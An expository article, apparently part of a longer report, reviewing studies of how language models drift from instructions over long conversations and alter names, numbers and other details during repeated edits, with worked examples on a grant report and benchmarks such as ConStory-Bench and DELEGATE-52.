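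Dongre and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B on multi-turn tasks. In one task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules on length and tone, while the user asked for increasingly informal changes. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's scores from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

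These results are evidence against runaway growth over a few turns, but only weak evidence for a force that pulls drift back. The team tested for such a force by fitting a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and treating a negative slope as evidence of it. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, the slope was −1.05. A slope of −1 means the next value is a constant plus noise, regardless of the current value, and a series of independent random numbers would also give this slope.

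With reminders, the fitted equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The slope for the 8B model with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, this slope implies swings that grow by a factor of 1.44 each turn, which violates the assumption that $\lambda < 1$.

### Personas over 100 turns

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular character. It applies to every reply, so compliance is easy to track over a session. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran dialogues of more than 100 turns. A judge model rated the replies for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when the user wanted practical help, such as a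 recipe, than when the user interviewed the character.

The decline occurred even though no model had filled its context window. Gemini's longest dialogue used 87,000 tokens of a one-million-token window, and the other models also had space left. Larger models declined less, but even the largest showed a significant decline.

The models moved back towards the way they write with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. The number of word patterns that distinguished their writing with a persona from their writing without one fell by 41%. This suggests that assessors should watch most closely the instructions that go against a model's habits. A model writing about a venue in York would probably use pounds by default, so the euro rule is at greater risk than a rule asking for pounds would be.

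### ContextEcho and the anchor test

A model's usual manner can change during coding sessions, even though nobody has assigned it a character. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model often replies that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may name Python. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 3 for how far it kept the usual assistant manner, and the team compared this with the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

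In one session of 1,242 turns, the real history lowered the score by at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. This gap appeared early, by the first step for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 for Sonnet 4.6. Across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. The average gap depends heavily on the judge model, ranging from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges. Newer models varied just as widely in September 2026 tests, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

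Nobody in these sessions had told the model to withhold its opinions, so this change of manner did not break an instruction. Two further tests are more directly relevant to fidelity. In a chat without tools, the team asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models tested complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the real history than after filler. Opus 4.1 had the 18-point drop even though its manner had not changed, so the persona score is a poor measure of compliance. Most models from other companies kept to the format, though several wrote far more than they had after filler.

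The same history helped the models make the next tool call in the coding task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small and Kimi K2.6 all matched the recorded call more closely than they did after an equally long history from an unrelated task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the file names and error messages in the history, not to the drift. For Sonnet 4.6, almost all of the gain came from cases where the task continued unchanged. When failed calls are scored as zero, the advantage remains significant only for Kimi K2.6.

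The team then tried to restore the model's usual manner with an "anchor", a short exchange that reminds the model it is an AI without preferences and shows it a one-line reply. They compared the anchor with a placebo, an exchange in the same format about unit conversions.

| Added text (Claude Sonnet 5) | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
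| Anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The anchor contains instructions for answering the kind of question that follows, so a high score is unsurprising. The placebo's gain is more interesting because it shows that a brief, orderly exchange helps regardless of its content. On four other output formats, the placebo did as well as the anchor. Compliance was 82% with no added text, 95% immediately after the anchor and 97% immediately after the placebo. About 100 messages later, it had fallen to 85% with the anchor and 82% with the placebo.

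Restating the session's original goal changed the model's manner only temporarily, a less encouraging result than Dongre and colleagues got with reminders. In Kruthof's study, having the model go over the brief again after turns 2 and 4 cut the share of failing runs from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but made almost no difference for Llama 3.3 70B. A user who wants euros in the closing summary is therefore safer repeating that rule in the request for the summary than relying on a general reminder given 30 turns earlier.

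### Twelve facts over 200 turns

Ma and Liu (2025) found no decline in a test reported in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later message combined 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it contradicting the facts, with a request for a summary of the session or a question that depended on the 12 items. The DeepSeek model kept all 12 through turn 200, and GPT-4o kept them through turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time.

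The model restated the facts in its summaries, so the conversation always contained a recent copy. Ma and Liu acknowledge that the test mostly measures retrieval, and they report only one conversation for each model. Another of their experiments shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction even when it doesn't have to retain it over a long conversation. When a single message asked GPT-4o for eight to ten items, it gave five, and when asked for 1,000 words, it wrote 326.

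### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Ding and colleagues subtract the model's score after filler text of equal length, which removes any decline caused by length alone. Dongre and colleagues' reference model reads the same history as the tested model, so if both drift the same way, the divergence between them stays flat. Canaverde and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues compare late replies with early ones, so their curves include the effects of everything that changes during the session. A model that slowly gets worse with length could produce a flat line in the first two studies and a falling one in the others.

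The number of turns also affects which changes an experiment can detect. A steady fall of 26% over 50 turns is about half a per cent per turn, or under 4% over eight turns, which would be hard to see in data as noisy as Dongre and colleagues'. Short experiments are better at detecting sudden changes. Under Kruthof's pressure prompts, the share of failing runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite jumped from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, then rose more slowly to 87% by turn 5.

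Tasks differ in how often they require the model to use an instruction. Ma and Liu's questions called for the 12 facts throughout the conversation, whereas the grant session can go ten turns without a mention of money before the model has to apply the euro rule unprompted. Some tasks also get easier as information accumulates. In *PASK* (2026), which tests how well models anticipate what a user needs, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in turns 1 to 4 to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12. An assessor who assumes the first reply is the best could miss a later decline from a higher level.

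The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 suggests that results differ at least as much between models as between methods. There is fairly good evidence that the models Canaverde and colleagues tested, which were mostly small and mid-sized, gradually get worse at following a single instruction. The evidence that compliance levels off comes mainly from short runs or from measures that subtract the effect of length. Neither shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle a euro rule over 60 turns, so the compliance plot for the session itself is a better guide than any published curve.

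## Checking names, numbers and other details

To check a draft for changed details, the assessor extracts every name, number, date and unit and links each mention to its entry in the reference record. Each linked mention then goes into one of four classes:

- *Identical:* the mention matches the record exactly.
- *Allowed variant:* the form differs but the meaning is the same, as in "Ms Kowalczyk" for Marta Kowalczyk.
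- *Announced change:* the user asked for the change, or the model mentions it.
- *Unacknowledged change:* any other difference from the record.

The closing summary of the grant report gives this result.

| Mention | Entry in the record | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | York (turn 20) | Unacknowledged change |
| Marta Kowalska | Marta Kowalczyk (turn 1) | Unacknowledged change |
| 321 participants | 312 (turn 1) | Unacknowledged change |
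| 40 volunteers | "perhaps 40" (turn 15) | Identical number |
| £4,200 | None | Search the session |
| €5,500 | None | Search the session |

The assessor uses the words "project lead" and "Marta" to match Kowalska to the entry for Kowalczyk, then compares the surnames. A spellchecker may accept both. A program that allows for Polish grammatical endings might also miss the error, because Kowalska is the feminine form of Kowalski, but Kowalczyk is a different surname.

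The word "participants" links the two figures. The model swapped the last two digits of 312, and the result, 321, is only 3% higher, so it looks just as plausible. If the model had written "I've changed the number of participants to 321", the new figure could still be wrong, but the user could see the change and object.

The volunteers pass the number check even though the draft has dropped "perhaps", so the assessor has to look for lost hedges separately.

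### Linking names to people

Programs often fail to recognise that two names refer to one person. During work on *Story Ribbons*, a 2025 tool for charting the plots of novels, a language model frequently missed the link between "Jane", "Jane Bennet" and "Miss Bennet" on its first pass. In *Serialization and the Character-System* (2026), software counted 190 characters in a French novel where human annotators had found 59. For another novel, *Indiana*, the count was nearly right, at 77 instead of 81, but the software still split the protagonist into several people.

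If a program records Marta Kowalska as a new person, it has no earlier surname to compare hers with, and the draft passes. A very lenient rule, such as one that accepts any shared part of a name, also passes the draft because "Marta" still matches.

Suppose the project also has a treasurer, Małgorzata Kowalska, whom everyone calls Gosia. "Gosia" is an accepted variant, though it looks unlike "Małgorzata". "Ms Kowalska" is correct in a sentence about the accounts but wrong in one about the project lead. Checking the spelling can't settle either case, so the record needs each person's role and accepted short forms.

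A model can help by collecting the different forms of each name. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for every recurring name in a translated document with all its renderings exactly as they appear, so a person can easily check which renderings belong to the same name. But this checks only for consistency within the document, so a draft that wrongly used Kowalska throughout would pass.

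Models may confuse records that share a format more often than records with similar names. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models answered questions from about 300 records. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 100% of the time when the misleading records had similar names, but 89% when they had different names and the same format as the right record. GPT-4.1 was right 98% and 97% of the time, respectively. An assessor should therefore also check for values taken from a similar entry, such as the attendance at a different event.

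### Rounding, units and what a number refers to

Searching a draft for "312" also matches "€1,312". *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem with "1" inside "1.7" and the unit "Pa" inside "PaRMS". A program should therefore compare whole values, with a rule for how much rounding to allow.

Published tests use different rules to decide whether two numbers match. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, requires the same value unless the answer key sets a tolerance. *FinLFQA* (2025), which covers financial questions, allows a difference of 1%. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one, so $1,230 million matches $1.23 billion. If the record has 312, the rules treat other values as follows.

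| Rule | 321 | 315 | 310 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Within 1% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Equal at the coarser precision | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The last rule suits the grant report best, since "about 300 participants" is ordinary rounding and 315 is a mistake. But it also accepts "300 participants" without "about", which a funder could take as an exact count. Budget figures need the strict rule, with currency symbols checked too. The version in *LongDS-Bench* ignores them and would accept £4,200 in place of €4,200.

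Whether an exact unit conversion counts as a change is a matter of judgement. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, built a checker that counts "two decades" becoming "twenty years" as a change, but an AI auditor did not count it as one. In the audit, 90% of the changes the checker flagged were real if such conversions count, and 84% if they don't. An exact conversion is best treated as an allowed variant unless an instruction fixes the unit. Converting pounds to euros depends on the exchange rate, so the new amount needs its own row in the record, with the rate and date.

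A value can match one in the record and still be wrong. *LOOMSUM* (2026), on summaries of financial reports, counts a number as correct only if it is attached to the right measure, entity, unit and period. By that standard, "312 volunteers" is an error even though 312 appears in the record.

### Errors in long stories: ConStory-Bench

The largest counts of changed details come from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The prompts ask a model to write from a minimal premise, continue an opening, expand an outline, or fill in the story between a given beginning and ending. A checker based on the model o4-mini then looks for contradictions in each story, using five categories and 19 subtypes.

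| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; one person in two places; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Contradictory memories; implausible knowledge; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Broken world rules; broken social norms; geographical contradictions |
| Facts and details | Changed appearance; confused names; mismatched quantities |
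| Narration and style | Shifts in viewpoint; shifts in tone; shifts in style |

A Captain Richardson who becomes Captain Robinson four paragraphs later is a confused name. Mismatched quantities include ages, distances and prices.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is an error density. If story $i$ has $e_i$ errors and $w_i$ words, its density is

$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{w_i / 10{,}000},$$

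and a model's score is the average of $d_i$ over its stories. Two errors in 8,000 words give $2/0.8 = 2.5$ errors per 10,000 words. The five stories below come from the paper's own illustration.

| Story | Words | Errors | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average density is 1.43 errors per 10,000 words. Dividing the total of 6 errors by the total of 32,800 words gives 1.83. The paper's illustration uses this pooled figure, although its definition of the measure calls for the average. The two differ because averaging gives each story equal weight, while pooling gives longer stories more. One error in the 800-word story would give that story a density of 12.5, raising the average to 3.93 but the pooled figure only to 2.13.

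This matters for models that write much less than the prompt asks for. The last column below divides each model's average errors per story by its average length.

| Model | Average words | Reported density | Pooled density (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
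| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 3.66 | 1.23 |

The reported error densities differ by a factor of 32. LongAlign-13B has the highest, but by the pooled measure it does much better than MiniMax-M1 and almost as well as Kimi K2. GPT-5 does best on both measures, with about one reported error for every eleven stories.

"Facts and details" was the largest category for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its score combines names and quantities with appearance. The score also understates repeated errors. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that the released code counts the subtypes that occur in a story, so five changed names add no more to the score than one.

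### Length and position

Errors grew roughly in proportion to length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the error rate per word stays about the same, so a draft twice as long should contain about twice as many errors.

The count of contradictions becomes unreliable beyond 10,000 words, because a judge model doesn't list them all in a very long text. Wan and Chen saw the reported density of contradictions fall by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and fall again between 50,000 and 100,000, without any sign that the writing had improved. They therefore had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against all the earlier text, and report only the errors in that last part.

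One study compared two ways of writing a story chapter by chapter. In one, the model worked from a summary that it rewrote after each chapter. In the other, it kept a structured list of characters, events and unresolved plot points, and could search and correct earlier chapters. The table shows the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
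|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, list | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, list | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Part of the rise between 10,000 and 20,000 words probably comes from the method, because at 10,000 words the judge checks the whole story, including opening chapters that have little before them to contradict. Beyond 20,000 words, the rate rises only slightly with the summary and hardly at all with the list.

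The list resembles a reference record, but it wasn't the only source of the gain. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the list raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing access to earlier chapters raised it to 9.8. Looking up the exact earlier wording evidently helps at least as much as having a list.

The evidence on where errors cluster is weaker. Li, Guo and colleagues report that most contradictions occur 40% to 60% of the way through a story, but the average positions they give for the two subtypes most relevant here are at or before the 40% mark.

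| Subtype | Original fact | Contradiction | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Mismatched quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |

If every contradiction came after the fact it contradicts, the average distance for names would be $34.4 - 21.6 = 12.8$ points. The reported distance is 23.3, so the checker probably labelled the earlier passage as the contradiction in some pairs. An assessor shouldn't rely on these positions to decide which parts of a draft to skip.

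### Scores depend on the checker

Newer models have not clearly improved on these scores, but the comparison is hard. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the original o4-mini checker on stories of at least 12,000 words and reported a score of 1.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on prompts that supply only a premise. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and, also counting subtypes, gave the same model 6.2 on prompts of that type. The story lengths differed a little and the 1.32 comes from only five stories, but the choice of judge is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

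In the *ConWriter* tests at that length, GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.20 across all four prompt types. With 20 stories per model, those scores correspond to about two and five reported errors, respectively, which are too few to rank the models.

Each ConStory-Bench story is a single long output, with no user asking for revisions or correcting names. The checker compares each story only with itself, and it may count a deliberate plot twist as an error. The results show that models can lose track of details in their own text, but they don't measure how often this happens in a drafting session.

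### Rewriting, translation and changes across turns

Few studies directly measure changes to names and numbers across the turns of a conversation. The closest evidence comes from tasks where a model must carry details from one text into another.

Wang, Zhu and Chen tested 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human-written. In one rewrite, the tools altered or dropped 2 to 13 of 56 numbers and up to 8 of 23 names. These tools are meant to disguise text, so their error rates may well be higher than those of ordinary editing. An open model with 12 billion parameters, told to keep every fact, lost at most 2.8% of numbers and 1.1% of names in US government texts. In a development example, it misspelled "Champlain Towers South" as "Champlian Towers South". The checker missed the error because it didn't extract building names.

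A specialised translation model did similarly well in *Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation into Mizo, a language of north-east India. Of 842 names and other details that should have stayed the same, it kept 96.7%, altered 1.8% and dropped 1.5%. In one case, it changed "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". Both names refer to the same law, so this would be an allowed variant in a grant report, but perhaps not in a court document.

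Models copy much less reliably when there is a lot to copy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying lists of long decimals into code. On average, 63% of the numbers appeared exactly in the code when the list had 100 numbers, and 7% when it had 500. The test counted rounded numbers as missing, and some outputs may have hit a length limit. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of them, so these failures were often easier to notice than two swapped digits.

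The test closest to a session is by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *DelTA*, who measured how consistently models translate names within a document. If name $p$ appears $k_p$ times and $T_i(p)$ is its $i$-th translation, the score is the share of later translations that match the first:

$$\frac{\sum_p \sum_{i=2}^{k_p} \mathbf{1}[T_i(p) = T_1(p)]}{\sum_p (k_p - 1)}.$$

If a session has five mentions of Kowalczyk and the fourth is written as Kowalska, three of the four later mentions match the first, so the score is 75%. When a reference record is available, comparing all five mentions with it is better, because the first mention may be wrong.

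When GPT-4o-mini translated Chinese web novels into English one sentence at a time, with each sentence handled separately, 59% of later mentions of a name matched its first translation. The figure was 82% when the model translated ten sentences per turn in one long chat, and 89% with DelTA, a system that keeps a list of names and their first translations along with other notes. The chat history therefore helped, even though it contained the model's own inconsistencies. Some mismatches were harmless, and counting a short form as a match for the full name raised the long chat's figure to 92% and DelTA's to 96%.

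These rates probably exaggerate the problem for a grant report, because a translator from Chinese has to choose an English spelling for each name, whereas the drafting model only has to copy "Kowalczyk". In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo without DelTA kept 92% of later names consistent when it translated English talks into German, which uses the same alphabet, and 80% when it translated them into Chinese. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so even the German figure is a poor guide to how often a current model would change a surname over 60 turns.

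## Measuring damage to a document edited many times

A reference record covers only the details someone has listed. A budget or a long report can contain hundreds more, and a model that rewrites the whole file to carry out one request could change any of them. For such documents, the assessor can use the original file as the standard. The assessor asks the model for an edit, then for the exact reverse of that edit, and compares the result with the original. A perfect model would return the same content, so nobody has to write a correct answer in advance.

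### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, applied this method to 19 models. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with the ledger has three steps:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
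2. In a new chat, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one file in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

Suppose the ledger has 40 entries and the score is the share that come back intact (these numbers are invented). The merged file has 38 entries, three with wrong amounts, so 35 of the original 40 are intact and the score is 87.5%. The next round trip starts from this damaged file and converts the amounts to euros and back. If it spoils two more entries, the score drops to 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. The damage adds up because each result is compared with the original version.

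In symbols, let $s$ be the original document, $M$ the model, and $x_i^{\rightarrow}$ and $x_i^{\leftarrow}$ the instructions for the $i$-th edit and its reverse. Starting from $\hat{s}_0 = s$, each round trip produces an edited document $t_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat{s}_i$:

$$t_i = M(\hat{s}_{i-1};\, x_i^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s}_i = M(t_i;\, x_i^{\leftarrow}).$$

Each round trip counts as two interactions. The reconstruction score after $k$ interactions is

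$$RS@k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where sim measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers wrote a separate similarity program for each type of document, because general-purpose measures and judge models agreed only moderately with these specialised scores. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. The score stays the same if 200 g of butter is changed to 0.2 kg, but drops if it is changed to 800 g.

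Some edits lose information that the reverse edit needs. If a model reorders the sections of a report, for instance, nothing in the new version shows the old order. In such cases the instruction also requires the model to save the original order in a separate file.

### DELEGATE-52

The resulting benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, subtitles and fiction. It has 310 work environments, about six per field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten reversible edits. Each also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but irrelevant to the edits. In the Hack Club environment, for example, the distractors include the organisation's expense policy.

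Each model made ten round trips (20 interactions) in each environment. Most environments had fewer than ten edits, so the edits were repeated in a new order. The table shows the average reconstruction scores for ten of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
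| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 47.5% | 35.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 46.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The paper loosely describes this as corrupting a quarter or a half of the document's content. The tips in a recipe count for a fifth of the score however short they are, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

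Results varied greatly by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

Models did better on repetitive, structured files than on prose. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering documents averaged 97.3%, while everyday documents, such as recipes, averaged 89.9%. Scores also fell when edits combined several operations, from 94.0% for one operation to 82.6% for five. A grant report is mostly prose, so the Python result is weak evidence of how safely a model could restructure it.

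### Early scores and compounding

GPT 5 scored 91.5% after two interactions and 48.3% after 20, while Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1% and 64.1%. A short test would have ranked GPT 5 slightly higher, even though Kimi K2.5 was 15.8 percentage points ahead after 20 interactions.

The simplest way to extrapolate from a short test is to assume that every round trip preserves the same share of what is left. If the first round trip preserves a share $r$, ten would preserve $r^{10}$. For GPT 5, $r = 0.915$, so ten round trips would preserve $0.915^{10} \approx 41\%$.

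| Model | After 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 14% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 6% | 35.8% |

All 19 models finished above the prediction, but by very different margins. GPT 5 came closest to it because its rate of loss rose before levelling off. It lost 8.5% on the first round trip, then about 12% of what remained on each of the next two. Kimi K2.5 lost about 9% on the first, then 5% and 4%.

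One reason for the slower decline is that edits repeat. In a side experiment on one document from each of 50 fields, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it did the same edit ten times and at 66.9% when the edits varied. Three other GPT models showed similar gaps. An edit evidently does most of its damage the first time the model makes it.

The other likely reason is that the average combines documents that are damaged at different rates. Suppose half the documents come through every round trip undamaged and the other half keep 83% each time. The average after one round trip is 91.5%, the same as GPT 5's. After ten it is about 58%, well above the 41% predicted from the average, even though the rate of damage to each document never changed. A flattening average therefore doesn't show that further edits to a particular document have become safer.

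The three models that scored best after two interactions also scored best after 20, and the three worst stayed the worst. A short test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores or predict how much of a document will survive.

### Rare large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents mostly lose fidelity in large drops. Laban and colleagues found that round trips on which the score dropped by at least ten points accounted for 81% of the total loss for GPT 5.4, the lowest share of any model, and 97% for GPT 5 Nano, the highest.

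The researchers also report the average number of points lost to large drops across all runs. Dividing that by the share of runs with at least one such drop gives the average loss from large drops in an affected run, shown in the last column.

| Model | Runs with a large drop by interaction 20 | Share of loss from large drops | Points lost to them per affected run (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 86% | 50 |
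| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50% | 86% | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55% | 81% | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 87% | 61 |
| GPT 5 | 72% | 93% | 71 |
| GPT 4o | 96% | 96% | 93 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 80.9% doesn't describe a typical document, because about six runs in ten had no large drop and in the other four the document lost around half its score. Smaller losses added up to only about 3 points per run for Gemini and 6 for GPT 5.4. These smaller losses weren't much worse for weak models (about 4 points for GPT 4o), which differ mainly in how soon and how often they fail badly.

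This also helps explain why the results for GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 diverged. On the first round trip, GPT 5 had large drops in slightly fewer runs than Kimi K2.5 (15% compared with 19%). By the end, GPT 5 had more large drops than Kimi K2.5, and its drops were larger.

A large drop in score can come from many small errors made at once, or from one error that makes a whole section unreadable to the scoring program. The researchers inspected the lowest scores during development and corrected the programs where they had rejected good output, so the second cause probably accounts for only a minority of cases.

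Given this pattern, a few clean edits are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a large drop on the first round trip. It is safer to save a copy before every edit and compare the latest version with the original at intervals. If something is missing, the assessor can find the edit that removed it by checking the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 20 copies this takes about five comparisons, provided the damage remained once it appeared.

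### Deleted or altered

A ledger that comes back with 20 entries instead of 40 is noticeably shorter. A ledger with 40 entries and ten wrong amounts looks fine. To separate these cases, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after a round trip. If the original has $n_{\text{ref}}$ elements, the result has $n_{\text{gen}}$, and the score is $RS$, then

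$$c = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{alteration} = c - RS.$$

In the invented ledger, 38 of 40 entries came back, so coverage $c$ is 95%. The score was 87.5%, so deletion accounts for 5 points of the 12.5-point loss and alteration for the other 7.5.

Across the 38 fields where such counts make sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models did less damage, but it is harder to see. Checking that no section has disappeared would catch much of the damage from GPT 4o but miss most of the damage from Opus.

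The formula can count deletion as alteration. If the merged ledger had also contained two duplicate entries, the count would be back to 40, and the whole loss of 12.5 points would appear as alteration. The researchers therefore also labelled individual failures by type. By this measure, deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. The two models rank in the same order as under the formula, but the gap is much narrower, perhaps because labelling counts each failure once, whether it removed two entries or 200.

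### Longer documents, distractor files and more edits

To study the effect of length, the team took one document from each of five fields and cut it to six sizes, then ran GPT 5.4 on every version without distractor files.

| Document size (tokens) | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
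| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

With five documents per size, single figures are noisy, but the trend after 20 interactions is clear. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. The paper calls this snowballing, which I think overstates it. If length did the same extra harm on each of the ten round trips, its effect could grow up to tenfold, but it grew only about fivefold. Long documents fall further behind with every edit, but the harm per edit does not seem to increase.

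The next table shows scores after 20 interactions for four GPT models under the standard conditions, without the distractor files, and with tools for reading and changing files.

| Model | Standard | Without distractor files | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% |

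Removing the irrelevant files made little difference at first. After two interactions, GPT 5.4's score was 0.4 points higher without them, and GPT 4.1's was slightly lower. By the end, removing them had raised every model's score by between 3 and 8 points. Someone editing a grant report can easily take the same precaution by giving the model the budget section alone when only the budget needs work, and leaving out the funder's guidelines unless the edit depends on them.

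Scores fell further in longer runs, reaching 58.7% for GPT 5.4 and 33.3% for GPT 4.1 after 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions and 14 more in the next 80. The longer runs only repeated the edits used in the shorter ones, so they may well understate the damage that 100 different edits would do.

### Why tools did not help

The most disputed part of the study is its finding that all four models did worse with tools, by 6 points on average. In the standard condition, the model had to read the distractor files and write out every changed file in full. With tools, it could read, write and delete files and run Python scripts, so it could ignore the distractor files and, in principle, change one line while leaving the rest alone.

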